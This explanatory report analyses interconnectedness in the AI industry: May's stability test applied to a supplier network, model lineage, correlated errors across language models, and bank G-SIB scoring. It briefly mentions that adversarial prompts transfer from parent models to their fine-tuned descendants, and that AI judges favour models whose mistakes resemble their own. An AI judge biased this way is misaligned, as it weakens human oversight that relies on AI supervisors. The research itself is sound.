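May's random table mixes every kind of relationship. Allesina and Tang worked out how stability changes when all the links are of one kind. The last column assumes a connectance of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5.

| Kind of link | Limit on σ√(SC) | Number of parts at which the system becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 2.75 | 304 |
| Random | 1 | 40 |
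| Mixture of competition and mutual benefit | 0.61 | 15 |

Predators and prey damp each other's changes, because more rabbits feed more foxes, which then eat more rabbits. Competitors amplify changes, because a rise in one lowers the other, which gives the first more room to grow. Partners that benefit each other also amplify changes. If every link in the system is mutually beneficial, the effects never cancel, so their total grows with the number of links instead of its square root. The condition for stability becomes σ(S − 1)C < 1.25. The 100 companies with a σ of 0.30 score 2.97 on this test, more than twice the limit, even though they pass May's test.

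Most links in the AI industry are probably of the amplifying kinds. A chipmaker and a cloud company help each other grow, and rival laboratories hold each other back. Predator-prey pairs may exist but are probably less common. For example, a company that trains its model on a rival's outputs could gain at the rival's expense. If most links do amplify, May's limit of 1 is too high for AI.

A common objection to May is that real networks are not random. Allesina and Tang found that realistic structure made food webs less stable, although ecologists had generally expected the opposite. With a connectance of 0.25 and a σ of 0.2, an unstructured predator-prey system could have 482 species and still be stable at least half the time. When they arranged the links according to two standard models of food webs, that number fell to 417 for one model and 202 for the other. They point out that they gave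 all links the same average strength, whereas species with many partners tend to have a weaker link to each one. This pattern could restore stability, so structure and strength have to be measured together.

Real networks also have hubs. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a review of the theory, gives a version of May's condition for networks in which some parts have far more links than others:

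σ√((S − 1)Cξ) < 1

Here ξ is the average of the squared number of links per part, divided by the square of the average number of links per part. It equals 1 if every part has the same number of links and rises as more of the links are concentrated in a few hubs.

Adding parts to a system may not make it less stable. Dyke and Weaver (2013), in *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems*, modelled organisms that affect one another only through shared conditions such as temperature, and that each thrive only within a limited range. Adding more kinds of organism made the model more stable up to a point and then made no difference, but adding more environmental variables made conditions more likely to leave the habitable range. AI companies also affect one another through shared conditions, such as the price of chips, so May's model of direct links may be the wrong one for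 some of their interactions.

These results are all about equations. Allesina and Tang checked their formulas against thousands of computer-generated tables, which shows that the mathematics is right but doesn't show that real ecosystems or industries collapse when they cross the limit.

### A map of AI organisations

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) built a public dataset of links between organisations that develop, supply, fund, use or regulate AI. They began with 36 model providers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Hugging Face. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, they searched Google for each provider's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". The searches produced over 13,000 documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs.

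A language model read each document twice and listed the relationships it found. For each relationship, it recorded the two organisations, its type and direction, whether it was established or only proposed, and a supporting passage from the text. One entry records that Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

The same company often appears under several names, so Cen and colleagues merged similar spellings and then grouped subsidiaries with their parents (DeepMind becomes part of Google). That left about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, they dropped any organisation with fewer than three records, which left 4,520. They also removed people, relationships that had ended, and purely competitive relationships.

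To check the language model's accuracy, they drew 50 records at random and compared five fields in each with the original source. Forty-five were correct in every field, one listed a completed investment as proposed, and four could not be checked, for instance because the page had disappeared. One error in 46 is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 12 per cent. The check also covers only recorded links, so it doesn't measure how many real links the search missed.

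### Who is at the centre

Google has the most links (1,345), followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Other measures of importance change the order. OpenAI ranks first on PageRank, which gives extra weight to links from well-connected organisations. NVIDIA reaches the most organisations in two steps down the supply chain. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first on a measure of how far upstream a supplier is, although it is not among the 15 organisations with the most links.

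All 15 of those organisations are among the 36 names that Cen and colleagues searched for. Some of them would surely be at the centre of any map of AI. But a search for news about Snowflake will find its partners, and nobody ran the same search for TSMC, so the ranking cannot show whether the 36 providers are more central than companies outside the list.

The most connected tenth of companies account for 80 per cent of the company-to-company relationships. The HHI, calculated here from shares of relationships instead of sales, is 200 out of a maximum of 10,000. This would be very low for a market, but the calculation covers 3,677 companies, and only 51 companies with equal shares would produce the same score. The HHI is higher for computing hardware (540) and models (360).

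Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising over time, but by one of their three measures it is falling. The share of the top tenth and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, have both risen. The equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also risen, which means that the HHI has fallen. These trends can occur together if, for example, a network grows from 10 companies to 100. At first, the largest company has half of all links and the other nine share the rest equally. Later, ten large companies have 8 per cent each and the other 90 share what remains. The top tenth's share has risen from 50 to 80 per cent, while the HHI has fallen from about 2,800 to 640. If the worry is that one company's failure could bring down the rest, the fall in the HHI is probably the more relevant trend.

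The dataset also suggests which organisations are chokepoints, whose failure would cut off many others. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the network into communities whose members have many links to each other, then counted each organisation's partners in other communities. Google has 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. Among hardware relationships, NVIDIA has 165 and the next company, AMD, has 48. They infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these companies that link communities, which is plausible, but they did not test this against any actual failure.

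Some links last a long time. Documents mention a relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months, and one between Anthropic and Google in 44. The number of organisations and links per quarter rises steadily, most sharply from late 2024 into early 2025. This rise could reflect more deals, more reporting of deals, or both.

### Deriving the connectance

Cen and colleagues do not report connectance, but it can be calculated from their counts. They give 37,472 links for the network of 4,520 organisations, but that figure counts the same pair again for each month and each type of relationship. Microsoft and OpenAI alone account for at least 134 of these links. Connectance requires the number of distinct pairs with any link, which they report for three earlier stages of the data cleaning.

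The 9,699 organisations form about 47 million possible pairs, of which 20,228 are linked, so the connectance is 0.043 per cent. For the final network of 4,520 organisations, we can only say that between 12,346 and 20,228 pairs are linked. The last step only removed organisations, so it could not add linked pairs. It removed 7,882 records, and each lost pair had at least one record, so at most 7,882 pairs were lost.

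| Stage of cleaning | Organisations | Linked pairs | Connectance | Partners per organisation | σ at May's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names as extracted | 15,406 | 29,053 | 0.024% | 3.8 | 0.51 |
| Similar spellings merged | 12,907 | 25,617 | 0.031% | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Subsidiaries merged | 9,699 | 20,228 | 0.043% | 4.2 | 0.49 |
| Rare organisations dropped | 4,520 | 12,346 to 20,228 | 0.12–0.20% | 5.5–9.0 | 0.33–0.43 |

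Cleaning the data raises the connectance by a factor of five to eight without any change in the industry. Anyone who reported connectance alone as an indicator of risk could get almost any trend by changing the filter. May's limit is less sensitive to these choices because it depends on the average number of partners, and dropping small organisations lowers S while raising C. The last column gives the typical interaction strength at which each version of the network would become unstable if every link carries effects in both directions. That strength varies by a factor of only about 1.5.

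The correction for hubs makes a much larger difference. The value of ξ equals the number of organisations times the HHI of their links (on a scale from 0 to 1), and Cen and colleagues' figures for companies give about 72. If the final network is equally uneven, dividing by the square root of 72 (about 8.5) lowers its limit on σ from 0.33–0.43 to 0.04–0.05. This estimate is rough and probably too strict, because the HHI counts long-running and well-reported relationships repeatedly. Still, it suggests that the network's unevenness matters more than its connectance.

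### The missing interaction strengths

None of this shows whether the AI industry is above or below the limit, because the dataset contains no interaction strengths. A link means only that a document mentioned a relationship, not that one organisation would suffer much if the other failed. The links that remain after filtering include NVIDIA's investment in the cloud company Nebius and a letter in which Disney accused Google of copyright infringement, and each counts as one link.

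Suppose a start-up rents all its computing power from one cloud company. Left alone, it would recover from disturbances at a rate of 1 per month. If a 10 per cent fall in the cloud company's capacity makes the start-up's output shrink by 8 per cent per month, the interaction strength is 0.8. A second start-up can move its work between several suppliers, so the same fall shrinks its output by only 1 per cent per month, and the interaction strength is 0.1. The dataset would record both relationships as "provision". The network would pass May's original test in every row of the table if 0.1 were typical of the industry, and fail in every row if 0.8 were typical. With the correction for hubs, it could fail even at 0.1.

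The number of documents that mention a relationship is a poor measure of its strength. About 80 per cent of the monthly links appear in a single document, while 35 documents covered the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2026. These differences mostly reflect what journalists find interesting, so the counts can be misleading. TSMC, for example, manufactures the leading AI chips that NVIDIA and AMD design, but it has 27 partners outside its own community in the hardware network, one fewer than OpenAI.

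The amount of money in a deal would be a better guide, but public figures are often unreliable. In February 2026, one article described a letter of intent for NVIDIA to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, while another, published the same day, said that NVIDIA was close to investing about $20 billion. Even an accurate figure would not show how easily OpenAI could do without the deal.

To estimate interaction strengths, an analyst would need to know how much of each input a company gets from each supplier, how long it would take to switch, and how much spare capacity it has. Spare capacity also affects self-damping. May set self-damping at 1, but it surely differs between a start-up with two months of cash and a company like Microsoft. Companies have this information, but they also have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

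May's formula also has a problem that better data would not solve. It describes small disturbances to a system at equilibrium, but the AI industry is growing quickly and may not have an equilibrium to return to, and the failure of a large supplier is not a small disturbance.

### Links that the search misses

Public documents leave out confidential contracts, and companies have more reason to announce a partnership than to reveal that they depend on a single supplier. Cen and colleagues also searched only in English, with the search location set to San Francisco, and paywalls kept them from reading many articles. Chinese companies are on the starting list, but much of the reporting on their suppliers is in Chinese.

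If half of all linked pairs are missing from the network of 9,699 organisations, including them would double the average number of partners to 8.3 and lower the σ at May's limit from 0.49 to 0.35. The formula is reasonably robust to this kind of error if the missing links are spread evenly, but they probably are not. The search is unlikely to find a supply link between two small companies if no article mentions them alongside one of the 36 providers. The outer parts of the network therefore look emptier than they are, which makes the centre look more dominant and pushes up ξ.

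Many dependencies also exist without a deal between the organisations involved. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls the water supply for cooling the data centres that AI systems run on. The water company and the AI developer might have no contract, but a fault at either could shut down both.

### Models that descend from other models

The models on Hugging Face form a different kind of network, in which a link means that a developer made one model from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models on the platform. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 recorded descendants over five generations.

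Their data contain 191,072 links from a model to a fine-tuned version of it, a connectance of about one in nine million, which is far below that of the supplier network. But the data also contain nearly 120 million pairs of models with the same parent. Like agents that share a foundation model, these siblings can all inherit one flaw even though no link joins them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites evidence that this happens, namely that adversarial prompts (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) work better on a model's descendants if the attacker developed them on the parent instead of on an unrelated model.

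The people who upload models declare these links themselves, and Hugging Face does not verify them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study which found that more than 60 per cent of models on the platform document no parent. Some of these may have no parent, so the share of missing links is unknown. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40 to 45 per cent of respondents who make or use such models named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's origins. Laufer and colleagues found that a child model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's.

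In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) dealt with the gaps by paying trained annotators to record the origins of 2,875 popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Focusing on popular models is sensible if the aim is to measure exposure, since a missing link matters more for a model with a million users than for one with ten.

Links between models, unlike those between companies, can also be checked without trusting anyone's account. Bin Adil and Aamir's software compares samples of two models' parameters, which usually stay similar after fine-tuning. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one, with no false matches. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, which combines the parameters of several others. In one case, its estimates were within 0.011 of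 the published proportions.

These proportions are the closest thing to an interaction strength in either network. They are only a proxy, because a parent that contributes 60 per cent of a model's parameters does not necessarily pass on 60 per cent of its flaws. The method also cannot detect distillation, since a model trained to imitate another's answers need not share any of its parameters. It works only if the parameters are public, which excludes the most capable models.

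### What an outage reveals

When a supplier fails, outsiders can briefly see how strongly others depend on it. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic between websites and their visitors, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare said that a configuration file for its bot-detection system had doubled in size and crashed the software that routes traffic. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

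The outage showed that two of the best-known AI services, though rivals, both depended on Cloudflare, and that its failure could stop people from using them within minutes even if the models were working. Cloudflare is not among the 15 most connected organisations in Cen and colleagues' rankings, so someone counting links would have had little warning of this risk.

An analyst could make a rough measurement from such an event. If a service normally receives 10 million requests an hour and received 3 million during the outage, losing this supplier cut its use by 70 per cent in the short term. Only the AI companies have those records, and user complaints on social media are a poor substitute. The figure would also measure the effect of a total failure, whereas May's formula needs the effect of a small one. A service that goes down when Cloudflare fails completely might cope easily if Cloudflare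 lost a tenth of its capacity.

As with outages of rival services, a few hours are too short to show the long-term effect. Within three weeks, an AI company might set up another route for its traffic, which would weaken the link.

An outage also gives no information about suppliers that have not failed. If TSMC stopped production tomorrow, ChatGPT would keep running because its chips are already installed. The damage would come over the following months, as new data centres went without chips. Cloudflare is the more important of the two suppliers if judged by the effect on the first day, but TSMC would probably be more important after a year without either.

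## Interconnectivity without contracts: models that make the same mistakes

The Cloudflare outage hit two rival AI services because they shared a supplier. AI systems with no commercial link can also fail together, because they make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes start from the same parent model. To measure the overlap, researchers give many models the same questions and compare the wrong answers. Outsiders can do this cheaply, but there is little evidence so far that overlap on test questions predicts joint failures in real use.

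Calling this interconnectivity stretches the word a little. The models' mistakes have a common cause, but one mistake does not lead to another in the way that a supplier's failure harms its customers. May's stability test doesn't apply here because it deals with disturbances that pass from one part of a system to the next.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can all lose it to one disease. Similarly, in an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) argued in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms then choose in a random order, and each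 hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose only one of three applicants is any good. Each firm's own list ranks that person first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. For the algorithm, the figures are 65, 20 and 15 per cent. If both firms draw up their own lists independently, one of them hires the good applicant 88 per cent of the time, because the second firm may spot someone the first overlooked. If both use the algorithm, this falls to 85 per cent, because both miss the good applicant whenever the algorithm ranks them last. Yet if one firm went back to its own list, its chance of hiring the good applicant would fall from 42.5 to 42.25 per cent, while its rival's would rise to 47.5. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, even though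 the two would make better hires overall if neither used it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) accepts that separate algorithms provide more information if each is as accurate as the shared one, but doubts that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss of overall welfare in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the risk there does not seem grave.

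### How often two models fail together

Suppose two models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for correlated errors:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With both error rates at 0.1, each square root is 0.3. A correlation of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045 to the 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 expected from independent errors, so both models fail in 5.5 per cent of cases. Someone who uses the second model to check the first would catch 90 per cent of its errors if the errors were independent, but only 45 per cent at this correlation.

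| Error rate of each model | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |

Joint failures can become less common even as the correlation between models' errors rises. If two models with error rates of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.25 are replaced by two with error rates of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the share of cases where both fail drops from 8 to 5.5 per cent.

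For the same reason, buying models from different families may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With another type of classifier, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

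With three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. Suppose three models each miss 10 of 100 questions, and each pair has 3 misses in common. All three fail on 3 per cent of the test if every pair shares the same 3 misses, and on none of it if each pair shares a different 3. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems, while estimates from the pairwise correlations ranged from 2.1 to 2.6 per cent. That result is based on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key could look like a failure by every model.

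### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied shared mistakes using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand for comparison.

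On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so random choice would give 33 per cent. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figure was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Comparing errors might therefore reveal some of the links that model documentation leaves out.

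This measure differs from the joint-failure rate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates how often two models are both wrong from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Only the first matters if the second model is a backup, because a backup that fails at the same time is useless whichever wrong answer it gives. A model used as a checker can still help when both are wrong, as long as its answer is different, because the disagreement shows that something is wrong.

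Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face data, pairs from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, pairs from the same developer agreed only 2.2 points more often, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often. Part of the accuracy effect may arise because some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may be more likely to pick them.

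A job-market simulation used the résumé ratings to examine the possible effects of shared errors. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would interview the same people. Some of those excluded were probably unsuited to the job.

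In a second simulation, firms could each hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found a job got one they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Firms using the latest models were best at hiring the applicants whom humans had rated highly, even though those models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models were. The models' accuracy seems to have mattered more than the lost diversity.

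### Correcting for accuracy

Accurate models agree on most questions simply because they are both right. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only at shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, keep all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

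For questions with four options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/3

The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same one of the three wrong answers. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would.

Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time have an expected agreement of 81.3 per cent. If they agree on 85 per cent of questions, κ is 0.20. Two models that are each right half the time have an expected agreement of 33.3 per cent, so if they agree on 70 per cent of questions, κ is 0.55. Without the correction for expected agreement, the accurate pair would look more alike, although the weaker pair exceeds its expected agreement by far more.

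The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of just its top choice. If one model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and another splits it 49 to 51, their top answers differ but their probabilities are nearly identical. Analysts who cannot see the probabilities can still use the simpler version.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that κ rose with accuracy. They also had nine models judge other models' answers. Even after controlling for accuracy, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, which is a problem for using one AI to supervise another.

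### Newer models

Most studies from 2026 also find substantial overlap in models' errors. Across 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. A standard formula converts this to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

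Newer models may also be more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance rose from 0.056 between two 2024 models to 0.178 between two 2026 models. But the 2026 group contained more closed and frontier models, so the rise may be due to model type rather than age.

Models' errors also overlap outside multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on numerical estimates and found an average error correlation of 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods less sensitive to extreme cases. Multiple choice can hide joint failures because a model that does not know the answer may guess correctly. When Chen removed the options from a set of graduate-level science questions, all the models failed on the same 12.7 per cent of them.

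One of the highest published figures is probably misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three older models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Every forecaster's error includes the same outcome, so this method produces high correlations almost automatically. Two forecasters who picked random numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 would have errors correlated at about 0.99. We also can't use such a figure in the joint-failure formula, which needs answers that are either right or wrong.

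### Shared flaws or hard questions

Errors can be strongly correlated even if the models have no flaw in common. Suppose 18 per cent of cases are hard, and two models each get 55 per cent of those wrong, independently of each other, and get the rest right. Each model is then wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and both are wrong in about 5.5 per cent, as with the correlation of 0.5 above.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative. But the statistical model infers difficulty from the same AI models' answers, so if all of them share a flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. When the paper analysed only OpenAI's models, which surely have a lot in common, the correlation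 seemed to vanish. It reappeared as the analysis expanded to include other developers' models.

They could not tell which explanation was right for Helm. In the Hugging Face data, the remaining pattern followed developers and model families, which suggests that some of the overlap there is real monoculture. They recommend testing a diverse set of models and reporting results under several definitions of independence.

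Kohli measured each question's difficulty independently of the models, by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. On the main dataset, difficulty measured this way explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would achieve. This result is not conclusive, because models may struggle with questions that humans find easy.

This dispute is largely irrelevant to estimating how often both systems will fail, because the answer is 5.5 per cent either way. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a second model with different training may avoid a shared flaw but will not make hard cases easier.

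### From test questions to real failures

Overlap in errors is a practical indicator to measure. Leaderboards already collect the answers, Chen's reported experiments cost about $270, and Kohli's results barely changed across three prompts and two randomness settings. But a deployed system has its own instructions, search tools and documents, which can create or remove overlap in ways a benchmark would not show. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three AI agents that look up evidence to decide how prediction-market questions turned out. Their error correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Combining the agents improved accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 9 if their errors had been independent.

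Software provides another test, closer to real work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, using different models and programming languages. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their errors were independent. Many of the failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Diversity still helped, because a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

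The best evidence from actual use comes from hiring. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would predict. They also analysed data from an earlier study of large employers that was not limited to one vendor's customers, and the rejection patterns closely matched independent decisions. The pymetrics data show that a shared vendor can produce joint rejections, but not that the rejections were mistakes. The algorithms were not language models, and nobody had compared their errors on a benchmark first.

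To test whether benchmark overlap predicts joint failure, researchers would need to measure the overlap within many pairs of models and record how often both models in each pair fail on the same real tasks. If the benchmark is informative, pairs with more overlap should fail together more often than other pairs with the same error rates. Tieman and Markou come closest to this design. They measured how similarly 38 models wrote answers to open-ended prompts, and used that to predict which pairs would share wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors on all ten, but the correlation was modest (−0.22 on average), and the outcomes were test scores rather than failures on real tasks. Nobody seems to have run the full test on deployed systems.

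Companies that send the same request to several models have some of the records needed to measure shared mistakes, but they often don't know which answers were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and this can be detected without an answer key. The check misses cases in which both models accept only the false claim, so it finds the fewest errors in models that rarely contradict themselves.

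## Interconnectedness of banks: a regulatory score and its possible use for AI

Measures of supplier links and shared mistakes are still confined to research, but bank regulators already use a similar idea. They score each of the world's largest banks for "interconnectedness", and the score helps to determine how much capital the bank must have (the money that its owners stand to lose before its creditors do). Outsiders can recalculate most of the score from published figures. But it measures something narrower than its name suggests, and there is good evidence that banks shrink at the end of the year to lower it. AI has a few of the things needed for such a score, but hardly any of the data.

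### How the score works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards that its members put into national law. Its *Scope and definitions* (2026) contains the rules for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the financial system worldwide. The rules use a composite indicator, a single score made by weighting and adding 13 indicators. These fall into five categories, each with a weight of 20 per cent.

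| Category | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries; liabilities to them | 10% |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial institutions; liabilities to them; securities the bank has issued | 6.67% |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments | 6.67% |
| | Share and bond issues underwritten; trading volume | 3.33% |
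| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; assets with no observable market price; securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% |

The formula for each indicator is

score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount / the total for all banks in the sample)

The sample is mainly the 75 largest banks in the world. A bank with 3 per cent of the sample total on each of the three interconnectedness indicators scores 300 basis points in that category, which adds 60 to its overall score. If it has 1 per cent of the total in each of the other four categories, each adds 20 points, and its overall score is 140.

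A bank with a score of 140 is a global systemically important bank (G-SIB), because the threshold is 130. Banks that score from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, which are assets counted in proportion to their risk under the rules. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every further 100 points up to 2.5 per cent, then jumps to 3.5 per cent at a score of 530. For a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a score of 140 means an extra €5 billion of capital. Supervisors can overrule the formula only in exceptional cases.

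The 2025 list has the same 29 banks as the year before, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025). It uses data from the end of 2024, but its capital surcharges apply from January 2027, so each surcharge reflects a bank's position two years earlier.

### What the score leaves out

The interconnectedness category adds up how much a bank owes and is owed, but does not identify its lenders and borrowers. A bank that borrows €100 billion from two lenders scores the same as one that borrows it from two hundred, although its failure could ruin both lenders, while the other bank's failure might ruin none. The published figures therefore could not be used in May's stability test, which needs data on the links between individual banks.

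The score also ranks banks relative to one another rather than measuring how interconnected the banking system is. If every bank doubled its lending to other banks, the system would be far more interconnected, but no bank's score would change. The scores of all the banks in the sample add up to about 10,000, so 75 identical banks would score about 133 each and all be G-SIBs, however much they lent to one another.

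The score also does not cover banks that are connected only because they are alike. Silicon Valley Bank was not a G-SIB when its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023. The panic spread to banks with similar customers and similar losses on bonds, and US authorities guaranteed all deposits at two failed banks. Similar banks can get into trouble together without contracts between them, as can AI models that make the same mistakes.

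The Basel Committee intends the score to show how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. Whether it does so is hard to test, because governments rarely let banks with high scores fail. Credit Suisse was on the list when it ran into trouble in March 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over, so nobody saw how much damage an uncontrolled failure would have done.

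### What made the score possible

Banks in the sample must give supervisors all the data, and those with exposures above €200 billion must also publish their 13 indicators. The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals and, as it announced for the 2025 assessment, the indicators of individual banks (Basel Committee, 2025).

When Cen and colleagues mapped the AI industry, they had to decide questions such as which subsidiaries belong to which company. For banks, accounting rules had already settled many of these questions. The score covers the whole consolidated group, uses the measure of size from an existing capital rule, and relies on exchange rates that the Basel Committee supplies. Banks sometimes correct their figures later. A correction by one bank changes every bank's score because it changes the total, but the Committee reports that such differences have typically been too small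 to move a bank to another bucket.

Regulators could also learn from a crisis. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a large money-market fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds. After that, most people accepted that debts between financial institutions and securities held by outsiders were worth counting. AI has had outages, but no failure large enough to show which links matter most.

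### Why 20 per cent?

The Committee set the five equal weights by convention rather than estimating them from past failures. The weights make no difference for a bank with the same share in every category, but they matter for banks with an unusual mix of business. Suppose Bank A is the bank from the earlier example, with 300 points for interconnectedness and 100 in every other category, while Bank B has 300 for size and 100 in every other category.

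| Weight of interconnectedness | Weight of each other category | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.5% | 120 | 145 |
| 20% | 20% | 140 | 140 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 200 | 125 |

With the official weights, the two banks tie and both are G-SIBs. With either of the other sets, only one bank is a G-SIB, and which one depends on the set. Someone who thinks contagion through debts is the main danger could reasonably prefer the weights in the last row, and the data would not prove them wrong.

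The categories overlap, so their stated weights also do not exactly match their effect on the score. For example, a loan from a French bank to a German bank raises the lender's size, its cross-border claims and its assets held with financial institutions, which have a combined weight of 37 per cent.

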